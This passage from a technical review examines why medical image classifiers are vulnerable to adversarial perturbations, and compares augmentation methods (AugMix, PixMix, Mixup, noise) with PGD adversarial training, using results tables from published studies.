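| PathMNIST | Tissue slides | 76.08 | 57.45 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | 83.68 | 73.85 |
| OctMNIST | Retinal OCT scans | 72.60 | 59.00 |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.71 | 67.88 |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.75 | 64.79 |

PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST have only two classes, too few for the unmodified AutoAttack set, so their results may come from a weaker test. The difference from the ordinary classifiers is far too large for this to matter much.

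The robust models were also more accurate under distribution shift, at least of an artificial kind. Mouton and colleagues tested all the models on copies of the images with blur, noise, altered contrast, JPEG compression and other corruptions. On PathMNIST, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while the robust model kept 45.78%. On corrupted OctMNIST images, the ordinary classifier scored 27.72% and the robust model 60.90%. Only on PneumoniaMNIST did the robust model not outperform the ordinary one. On the other tasks, the features that raised accuracy on familiar images seem to have hurt it once the images changed.

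These results make nonrobust features the best-supported explanation of why accurate diagnostic classifiers fail under attack. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a doctor could see it. This explanation also suggests that adding random noise during training can help only to a limited extent, because noise rarely reverses a nonrobust feature. The feature still predicts the label in noisy copies of the image, so training keeps strengthening it. Blur and compression may be different because they can erase fine texture. Mouton and colleagues did not train any model on the corruptions they tested, and they acknowledge that doing so could narrow the gap between robust and ordinary models on shifted images.

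### Steep loss surfaces and large networks

Photographs contain nonrobust features too, so those features can't explain why medical classifiers in particular would be fragile. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that medicine might be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks, for technical as well as financial reasons. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues looked for the technical reasons. They retrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed for photographs, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images, and then attacked it. At ε = 1/255, PGD cut accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on retinal photographs, from 94.0% to 0% on X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin images.

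On X-rays, a PGD attack with ε = 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 0.56%. This perturbation is less than half a grey level on either of the usual pixel scales, so saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase it. The result is therefore evidence about the classifier more than about any practical attack.

To find out why such small perturbations were enough, Ma and colleagues mapped the loss around individual images. They shifted each image by up to 8/255 in each of two directions, one taken from the classifier's own gradient and the other from the gradients of separately trained models. The loss rose steeply almost immediately around medical images but stayed nearly flat around photographs. Their main explanation was that ResNet-50 is too large for the task. Its middle layers responded to medical images with much simpler patterns than to photographs, which suggested that a two-class diagnosis needs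 only a fraction of the network's capacity. They proposed biological texture as a lesser cause, because the gradient was large over a wide area in some medical images. But they had attacked only ResNet-50, so their explanation based on network size was still a hypothesis.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested the effect of complexity on five networks. The simplest, CBR-LargeT, is a plain five-layer network, and the others are ResNets of 8 to 50 layers. With ordinary training, all five classified 95% to 97% of clean images correctly, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain the differences under attack. The table gives their percentage accuracy under PGD after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

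| Network | X-rays, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | OCT, ε = 2 | X-rays, adv. trained, ε = 10 | Skin, adv. trained, ε = 1 | OCT, adv. trained, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.4 | 92.6 | 78.4 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1 | 53.3 | 55.9 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 47.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4 | 41.8 | 38.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 43.6 | 36.1 | 61.1 | 74.9 | 68.0 |

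Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler models are more robust and advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the smallest model that performs adequately. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because by far the largest gap on X-rays and skin images is between CBR-LargeT and all the ResNets, which differ from it in design as well as size. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier work linking them to adversarial vulnerability. Among the ResNets, the smallest does best under PGD, but extra depth beyond 20 layers makes a consistent difference only on X-rays.

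The choice of ε also makes the differences between networks look larger. For the ordinarily trained networks, Rodriguez and colleagues reported each dataset at the value where the most and least robust networks were furthest apart. Those values can't be L-infinity limits on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, since a limit of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. This makes them hard to compare with Ma and colleagues' fractions of a grey level.

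After adversarial training, small networks were no longer consistently more robust. ResNet-8 was still the most robust on X-rays and skin images, but ResNet-50 was the most robust on OCT. ResNet-50 also had the best clean accuracy on OCT, at 88.7%, compared with 62.8% to 78.1% for the others. All the ResNets withstood much larger perturbations than before, so adversarial training matters much more for robustness than the number of layers. Rodriguez and colleagues also drew maps in which images lay closer to ResNet-50's decision boundary than to CBR-LargeT's. These maps are weak evidence because they were made by reducing the networks' features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which does not preserve distances.

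### Pretraining and shared data

When developers pretrain their networks on photographs, they usually use ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Bortsova and colleagues suspected that this common starting point makes medical models similar, which would help an attacker who has only a substitute for the target model. They trained pairs of models with and without pretraining, computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on one model of each pair, and used them to attack the other. The table shows the target's mean AUROC at ε = 0.02, for pixel values from −1 to 1.

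| Target and substitute | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Randomly initialised target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both randomly initialised, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
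| Both randomly initialised, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, the perturbations transferred almost perfectly between pretrained models with the same architecture and stayed very damaging when the architectures differed. Pretraining also made transfer more effective on X-rays, though by a smaller amount, but made it less effective on tissue patches. Bortsova and colleagues point out that pretraining also improved clean AUROC most on retinal photographs and not at all on tissue. They explain that models that benefit from ImageNet keep more of what they learned there, and so resemble each other more. With three datasets this is only a plausible reading, but it fits the results of a 2022 study. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* showed that universal perturbations computed from ordinary photographs, without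 any medical images, can fool medical classifiers built by retraining photograph models.

Shared training data helps the attacker as well. Bortsova and colleagues split each dataset into two halves with no patients in common and trained the target on one half. When the substitute had the same architecture and was trained on the same half, the attack reduced AUROC on tissue patches to 0.41. When the substitute was trained on the other half, AUROC stayed at 0.67. For retinal photographs, the figures were 0.44 with the same half and 0.56 with the other half, and the latter rose to 0.75 when the substitute's training set was halved. Other things being equal, a hospital model trained on private scans is therefore harder for an outsider to attack than one trained on a public dataset.

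The paper accordingly advises developers to consider avoiding standard architectures, pretraining and public data, as a complement to explicit defences. Doing so can greatly reduce performance on clean images. When Bortsova and colleagues trained retinal models on a tenth as many images, transferred attacks barely affected the randomly initialised ones, but their clean AUROC was only 0.61, which is hardly usable in a clinic. Pretrained models reached 0.88 on clean images and fell to 0.13 under an attack transferred from a pretrained model of the same architecture.

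Pretraining and shared data affect how easily an attacker without access to the model can find a harmful perturbation, but the perturbation exists either way, so they don't explain white-box vulnerability. Mouton and colleagues deliberately used no pretrained weights, and AutoAttack still broke their ordinary classifiers almost completely.

### The comparison with photographs

Ma and colleagues' best-known claim is that medical images are easier to attack than photographs. Dong and colleagues repeat it, and so does *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026. The review reports that perturbations of ε = 0.004 on a 0-to-1 scale, about one grey level, can reduce classifiers' accuracy to 6.4% on MRI scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 25.6% on CT scans. These losses are severe, but they do not show that medical images are easier to attack, because there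 is no comparison with photograph classifiers under the same attack.

The original comparison has a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues compared their own attacks, which succeeded at perturbations below 1/255, with a limit of more than 8/255 from a 2017 paper on photographs. Their attacks were untargeted and mostly against two-class classifiers. The attacks on photographs were targeted, which is harder, though perhaps not by enough to explain an eightfold difference. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that targeting a specific class only modestly increased the perturbation needed.

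Their June 2026 study also provides a better comparison. They ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs of food into 30 classes. At 256×256 pixels, 90% of the attacks succeeded with a mean squared change of no more than 2.08 × 10⁻⁶, on pixels from 0 to 1. Its square root is 0.0014, or about 0.37 of a grey level. This is an average over the image, whereas Ma and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel, so the two figures aren't directly interchangeable, but they are of the same order. Food classifiers can evidently fail at perturbations about as faint as those that defeat medical classifiers, and the supposed eightfold gap is probably due largely to the choice of attack.

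Ma and colleagues found that medical models had one advantage, because attacks on them were easier to detect than attacks on photograph classifiers. Simple detectors that examined a network's internal features separated attacked medical images from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. On photographs, similar detectors had often scored below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. The perturbations shifted the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image, which made its internal features easier to distinguish from those of clean images. But the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knew about them.

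Bortsova and colleagues raised a different objection to the claim. In their transfer attacks, perturbations became visible before they were highly effective, so medical systems may not be easy to attack without the model's weights. Visibility also depended on the type of image: an ε of 0.02 was faintly visible on X-rays but almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and images of tissue. The same ε therefore doesn't conceal an attack equally well on every kind of medical image, and there is no obvious value at which to compare medical images with ordinary photographs.

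Vulnerability also varies widely within medicine. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues evaluated seven models on three datasets and 18 diseases in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), and rejected earlier reports that PGD always succeeds. At ε = 1/255, the top-ranked disease stayed correct for 13.78% of images with a model trained on the NIH dataset, and for 1.62% with one trained on CheXpert, another large X-ray collection. When they instead counted how many of the top three diseases were right, a model trained on the Spanish PadChest collection led with 34.94%, against 21.41% for the NIH model. When they took the test images from CheXpert instead, the NIH model's top-ranked disease stayed correct for 34.38% of images.

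These figures show convincingly that one dataset and one metric cannot represent all chest X-rays. They are less convincing as evidence that some models resist attack, because much of the apparent resistance probably came from weak attacks. In the same study, raising ε from 0.5/255 to 4/255 increased the accuracy of the top answer from 3.84% to 8.06%. A properly optimised attack can't get weaker as its limit grows, because it can still use every smaller perturbation. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few for the larger search. When they redirected the attack towards diseases that seldom occur together with the original one, the NIH model's figure fell from 13.78% to about 3%.

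Classifiers with more classes seem to be easier to attack. Ma and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers with two, three and four classes. At ε = 0.3/255, FGSM reduced their accuracies to 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0% respectively. The order was the same under PGD, which left all three below 1%, but not under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Ghamizi and colleagues cite this result in reverse, as if more classes brought more resistance. Harder diagnoses may explain part of the effect, because clean accuracy also fell from 94.0% to 84.3% as classes were added, and the fourth class, nodules, is easy to confuse with the third, masses. If extra classes do make a classifier more vulnerable, photograph benchmarks with hundreds of classes should be easier to attack than a yes-or-no diagnosis, which counts against the idea that medical classifiers are unusually easy to attack.

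Resolution may be more important. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to four sizes, trained separate models for each, and measured the mean squared change needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. From 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, the change needed fell about sixfold on food photographs and more than twentyfold on images that the model had to trace to one of ten AI image generators. These ratios are for the most robust model at each size, usually one with adversarial training. None of the images were medical, but clinical scans are often larger than 400 pixels across. Mouton and colleagues' robust models kept 57% to 74% of answers correct on 32×32 images, and the same training may well protect less at the resolution a radiologist uses.

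Larger images can make a classifier more fragile when it uses the finer detail they contain. Extra pixels alone do not have this effect. If each pixel in the linear example were split into four identical ones, each with a quarter of the original weight, a one-level attack would move the score just as far. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect was strongest for the AI-generated images because telling the generators apart depends on weak cues. Some diagnoses also depend on weak cues, so they could show a similarly strong effect, but this has not been tested on medical images.

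Some theorists have gone further and argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if the images of a class are spread over the space of all possible images with a density of at most U, then the classifier either gets an image wrong or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε of it, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

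For a fixed average change per pixel, ε² grows in proportion to the number of pixel values n, so if U is held constant, the probability approaches 1 for any classifier as n increases. But real images fill only a tiny part of the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that a class occupies as exp(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. U must then be at least exp(λn), which pushes the bound far below zero and makes it uninformative. The estimates are rough, because the team had to pad each class to 30,000 images with altered copies. Still, they remove the main reason to think that geometry alone rules out a robust classifier, and leave open whether a better training method could produce one.

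## Training on randomly transformed images alone

### Minimising the average loss

Data augmentation replaces the loss on each stored image with the average loss over random transformations of it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of E_t[L(f_θ(t(x)), y)].

Here t is a transformation drawn from a distribution that the developer chooses, E_t is the average over those draws, and the label y stays the same. The software approximates this average by drawing one t each time it loads an image. A model that passes through the dataset 100 times therefore trains on up to 100 versions of every image, and the random differences between draws largely average out.

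No standard set of ranges exists, so the table gives examples. The flip and elastic settings come from Abe and Nyathi's *SULBA* (2026), a comparison of augmentation methods on 27 medical datasets. The brightness range comes from Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig's *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a collection of artificially corrupted medical images. The others are default settings in TorchIO, a software library for medical images.

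| Transformation | Example range | Variation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Up to 10° either way | Position of the patient or camera |
| Scaling | 90% to 110% of the original size | Distance, body size |
| Flip | Mirrored with 50% probability | Orientation of a slide or camera |
| Brightness | Multiplied by 1.1 to 1.9 | Exposure, lighting |
| Contrast (gamma) | Pixel values raised to a power of 0.74 to 1.35 | Scanner and display settings |
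| Blur | Gaussian, standard deviation up to 2 mm | Movement, poor focus |
| Noise | Gaussian, standard deviation up to 0.25 on normalised images | Low X-ray dose, sensor noise |
| Elastic warping | A 5×5×5 grid of points, each moved by up to 3 units per axis | Breathing, differences in anatomy |

Mixup and CutMix, two popular methods that combine pairs of images, also change the labels. Mixup averages two images pixel by pixel, as λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ with a random λ, and averages their labels with the same weights. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image covers. If a rectangle from a pneumonia X-ray covers 30% of the new image, the new label is 30% pneumonia, even if the rectangle shows only a shoulder.

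### When a transformation changes the diagnosis

Augmentation assumes that the original label still fits the transformed image. Blur can break this assumption in mammograms, where a diagnosis may depend on microcalcifications, specks of calcium often well under a millimetre wide. If a speck covers 2×2 pixels and is 100 grey levels brighter than the surrounding tissue, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of three pixels leaves its peak only about 7 levels brighter. If the image was labelled "suspicious" because of the specks, the model has to learn to predict that label without them, and training will favour whatever other pattern happens to predict it.

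Flipping an image of a skin lesion is harmless because a lesion has no natural left or right. Flipping a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which may not matter for diagnosing pneumonia but does matter if the answer includes a side. This is probably why random flipping lowered the combined score by 66.26 points in Abe and Nyathi's tests on OrganMNIST3D, where the model has to name the organ in a CT scan and the left and right kidneys are separate answers. The score is the sum of five percentages, apparently for each of two networks, so the average loss per percentage was probably between 6 and 7 points.

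Colour changes carry a similar risk. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) describe a recoloured photograph in which a bird seems to become a different species. Dermatologists and pathologists diagnose partly by colour, so random colour changes drawn from a wide range could make an image appear to show a different condition.

However, a transformed image doesn't have to look realistic to be useful. Abe and Nyathi's method slides an image along one axis and wraps the part that falls off onto the opposite edge, which can put a patient's shoulders below the diaphragm. On ten sets of two-dimensional images, it still improved the scores of both networks they tested, by 1.27% on average. Random rotation, the best conventional method, gained 0.56% and 0.61%, with margins of error wider than the gains. These scores are for unaltered test images, so they measure how well the models generalise,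 not how well they resist attacks.

### AugMix

A long chain of random transformations gives more variety than a single one, but it can also distort an image beyond recognition. AugMix keeps the variety by averaging several short chains with the original. For each training image, the procedure of Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues is as follows:

1. Build three chains. Each applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, shifting or posterisation (reducing the number of brightness levels), with a random strength where the operation has one.
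2. Apply each chain to the original image separately, which gives three altered images c₁, c₂ and c₃.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution, and take the weighted average of the altered images.
4. Draw a number m between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution, and blend the original back in: x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃).
5. Repeat the whole process to get a second, different mixture.

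With m = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixed image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. A badly distorted chain therefore appears only as a faint overlay.

The classifier then processes the original and both mixtures, giving three sets of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. The loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the three sets disagree. With M as their average,

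JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], and KL(p‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/Mᵢ).

Suppose the model gives a disease a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.8 and 0.4 on the mixtures. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.111. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), a study of augmentation for different network designs, gives AugMix's λ as 12, which makes the penalty 1.34. If the patient has the disease, the cross-entropy on the original is only 0.11. Raising the 0.4 to 0.8 would cut the penalty to about 0.10. This loss compares the label only with the prediction for the original image, and the predictions for the mixtures affect it only through the divergence.

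Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 15 artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. They excluded from training any operations that overlapped with those corruptions. A standard network misclassified 26.9% of the corrupted images. Training on one random chain of operations per image reduced the error to 17.0%, and adding the consistency penalty reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Adding Mixup to the full method raised the error to 13.3%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues describe AugMix among the training methods for their medical experiments.

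### Results on natural variation

Augmentation works best when the developer knows what kind of variation to expect. Di Salvo and colleagues wrote separate lists of corruptions for 12 medical datasets, such as air bubbles for tissue slides, speckle noise for ultrasound and dark corners for skin images. During training, their software applies one corruption from the list at a random strength, or none. This raised a ResNet-18's mean AUROC on corrupted test images from 84.1 to 93.3. RandAugment, a generic method they limited to one random operation at a time, raised it by 3.9 points, Mixup by 2.7 and CutMix by 1.0.

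Much of the 9.2-point gain depended on training and testing with the same corruptions. When Di Salvo and colleagues left a whole category of corruption, such as blur or noise, out of training and tested on it, the mean gain was 4.0 points, almost the same as RandAugment's. On skin images, the gain fell from 16.3 to 6.8 points. A hospital that knows which defects its scanners produce can therefore expect much more from targeted augmentation than one that has to guess.

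Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024), in *RoMIA*, tested chest X-ray classifiers on real smartphone photographs of X-rays, such as a clinic without a radiologist might send. Six networks trained on the original X-rays lost 10% to 14% in AUROC on the photographs. The team retrained them with a quarter of the training images replaced by versions with simulated glare, moiré patterns (the wavy stripes seen in photographs of screens) or a tilted viewpoint. They also fine-tuned the models on a mix of the original data and 500 X-rays from another source, and removed fine detail from each image before classifying it. AUROC on the photographs rose by 3% to 5%, and misclassifications fell by 22.6% on average.

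Each of the three steps helped when used alone, so augmentation accounts for only part of the improvement. Anand and colleagues also acknowledge that glare, moiré and tilt may have worked best because they suit the photographs in the test set. Even with all three steps, the models remained less accurate on photographs than on clean images.

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) reported a less encouraging result for skin cancer. The researchers trained classifiers on images with random rotations and changes in brightness and contrast, and these classifiers distinguished melanomas from moles about as well as dermatologists did. But applying the same kinds of transformation, along with mirror flips, to test images caused wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. Repeat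 photographs caused problems more often. Of 79 lesions with several pictures from the same clinic visit, 24 got conflicting answers.

The typical transformation nevertheless had little effect. On the sets that dermatologists had also assessed, the median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was 0.014. The failure rates are much higher than this would suggest because Young and colleagues counted a lesion as a failure if any of the transformations moved it across the decision threshold. They were in effect searching for the worst case on a small scale, and found failures that an average would have hidden. They suggest that models may fail partly because they can train on only a sample of the infinitely many possible rotations.

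Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model's answer stays correct under random changes to the image, so it measures average performance directly. In a study of tissue slides, Zhang and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the type of corruption. Their ResNet-18 scored 77.03% under changes in colour saturation and 66.03% under defocus, but only about 40% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 scored higher on defocus, at 72.32%, but hardly any higher on motion blur, at 40.74%. Developers can use such figures to decide which transformations to add to training.

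### Average loss and worst-case search

Adversarial attacks look for the maximum loss within a limit, and a low average doesn't guarantee a low maximum. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how far apart the two can be. If a classifier is linear, like the one in the previous section, and misclassifies a share μ of copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then the nearest misclassified image lies at an L2 distance of

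d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, d is 0.23. On a colour image of 32×32 pixels, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, so the attacker needs a change less than a twentieth as long as the noise that the model nearly always withstands. The gap grows with resolution. On a 224×224 greyscale X-ray the typical noise has a length of 22.4, almost 100 times the distance to the nearest error.

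The formula also shows why random sampling can miss a nearby error. At the same noise level, a linear model whose nearest error is 0.3 away misclassifies 0.135% of noisy copies, while one whose nearest error is 1.0 away misclassifies fewer than one in 10²³. A test with 100 random draws would usually find no errors in either model, and training on random draws would have almost no errors to correct.

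Although neural networks are not linear, Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance to their nearest errors fairly well. For one photograph, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies as a particular wrong class. The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so a distance predicted from errors in noise doesn't rule out much closer errors.

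The same problem affects transformations that the model has trained on. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that training on random rotations and shifts makes a model more accurate on other random ones, but not significantly more accurate when an attacker picks the worst one. That attacker chooses only an angle and two shifts, while someone attacking the pixels of an X-ray can choose 50,176 values. Finlayson and colleagues trained their diagnostic classifiers with random rotations and flips, and the classifiers scored 0% under PGD, a pixel attack.

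### Gains under FGSM and results under stronger attacks

Researchers who credit augmentation with improving adversarial robustness often test only FGSM, a one-step attack. An, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency guided data augmentation strategy for maximally utilizing an object's visual information*, built training images from the most eye-catching parts of four photographs. Under FGSM at ε = 0.03, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (the uncorrupted ten-class photograph set) from 42.02% without augmentation to 61.36%, compared with 50.00% for ordinary cropping and flipping and 56.65% for CutMix. They did not test any multi-step attacks.

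The 42.02% for the undefended model is a sign that the attack was weak. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on the same photographs with 20 steps of PGD at almost the same limit (8/255, or about 0.031), and its accuracy fell to zero.

Two studies tested Mixup against both one-step and multi-step attacks. *mixup* (2017), which introduced the method, reported that a Mixup model was 2.7 times more robust than an ordinary one under white-box FGSM, but that neither was robust when the attack took ten smaller steps. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) applies the same averaging to a network's internal features as well. It raised accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 from 36.32% to 77.50%, compared with 56.10% for a model trained on PGD examples. It brought no significant improvement under PGD, so FGSM results alone would wrongly rank it above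 PGD training.

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) offers a partial theoretical explanation. It shows that Mixup regularises models by pushing them to be smoother, and it derives a guarantee for single-step attacks. If the loss surface is curved, FGSM's single step can miss nearby harmful perturbations that PGD's smaller steps would find.

PRBench compares training methods under both random noise and worst-case attacks. The table gives results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after each of four kinds of training. The noise columns count only images that the model classified correctly before noise was added, and the attacks use a perturbation limit of 8/255.

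| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under random noise, up to 0.03 per pixel | Correct under random noise, up to 0.12 per pixel | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Worst of the random draws (CVaR) | 89.91 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 33.45 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 49.46 | 46.34 |

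Training on random noise greatly improved results under strong noise and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but it left the model defenceless against both attacks. Adversarial training did better under random noise too, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

The CVaR method draws 20 random perturbations per image and concentrates on those with the highest loss, which brings it closer to a worst-case search. The trained model had 33.45% accuracy under PGD, but 0% under both the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The training had therefore probably made the model harder for PGD to optimise against without making it much harder to fool.

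A network that is robust to noise may not be robust to other natural corruptions. On the corrupted photographs that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues used, adversarial training reduced the same network's error only from 26.9% to 26.2%, while AugMix reduced it to 11.2%. A clinic worried about blurred or badly exposed scans would have chosen the wrong defence if it had relied on the results for noise alone.

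### How much smoothing noise and mixing provide

Random noise does move the decision boundary, and a short calculation shows when the effect is large enough to matter. For small noise δ, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where g is the gradient and H describes how the gradient itself changes. Noise raises and lowers each pixel equally often, so the gradient term averages to zero. What remains is L(x) + (σ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ. FGSM gets its entire predicted gain from the gradient term, which noise training does not penalise directly. The remaining curvature term does push the model to make its scores less sensitive to pixel changes, but its weight grows with the square of the noise level.

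The PRBench experiment used weak noise, drawn uniformly up to 8/255, with a standard deviation of about 0.018. Ford and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4, more than 20 times as strong, which gives the curvature term nearly 500 times the weight, as far as the approximation holds. Noise training moved their models' decision boundaries further from the test images on average, though adversarial training moved them more. The zero in the PRBench table therefore cannot be generalised to all noise training. Strong noise is also the basis of randomised smoothing, which can be used to prove that a prediction is stable within a limited radius.

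Strong noise does not always preserve the label of a medical image. A standard deviation of 0.4 is about 100 grey levels, enough to hide a microcalcification or the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

Mixing can help against multi-step attacks too, if the limit is small. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, repeatedly blended training photographs with fractals and other intricate patterns. They attacked the resulting models with 20 steps of PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the limit in PRBench. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were:

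| Training | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 8.7 |
| Cutout (random patches masked out) | 4.0 |
| Mixup | 6.7 |
| CutMix | 7.9 |
| AugMix, without the consistency penalty | 13.2 |
| PixMix | 17.9 |

Training with PixMix doubled the baseline's accuracy without using attacked images. AugMix also helped, and might have done better with its consistency penalty. CutMix, which had added more than 14 points under FGSM in An and colleagues' test, did slightly worse here than plain cropping and flipping. Even with PixMix, the model misclassified more than four out of five images.

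The improvement also disappeared on larger images. On ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels, every model that Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tested fell to zero accuracy at the same limit of 2/255. ImageNet classifiers may be easier to attack than a two-way diagnostic classifier because they have 1,000 classes. But many diagnostic classifiers take images of this size, and few radiologists would notice a change of two grey levels.

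## Combining random transformations with adversarial training

### Minimising the worst-case loss

Random draws rarely hit the perturbations that an attacker would choose, so adversarial training searches for those perturbations and trains on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

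Data augmentation minimises the average loss over random transformations. This formula replaces that average with a maximum. The attack solves the inner maximisation, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds.

For a linear two-class model, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For the linear X-ray classifier described earlier, with 50,176 weights of size 0.01, an ε of one grey level lowers the lead from 1 to −0.97 and raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.29. Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level would raise the average loss by only about 0.00001.

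Adversarial training can reduce the attacker's gain by shrinking weights that an attack can use to lower the average lead by more than they raise it. If sick and healthy patients differ by d on average at some pixel, a weight of w there adds about wd/2 to the average lead, and an attack can subtract wε. The weight therefore helps under attack only if d is more than twice ε. A linear model trained at ε = 1/255 should drop its weight on a texture that differs by half a grey level, however well that texture predicts the disease. Adversarial training removes nonrobust features in this way, which is why it usually lowers clean accuracy.

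In a deep network, PGD finds an approximate solution to the inner problem. One training batch then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within ε to each image.
3. Starting from there, run K steps of PGD to raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and update the weights.
5. Discard the perturbed images, because they may not fool the new weights, and take the next batch.

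The fourth step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient computed this way still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst one. Neither condition holds exactly for a typical network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

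Madry et al. also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, so they conjectured that a model trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained with seven steps at ε = 8/255, correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images attacked with 20-step PGD. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a later method, was 44.04%, so the conjecture held up well for that model.

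### Computing cost and single-step training

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with seven attack steps therefore takes eight pairs of passes per batch instead of one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold. Large images require more computation still, since a 1024×1024 mammogram has 21 times as many pixels as a 224×224 X-ray.

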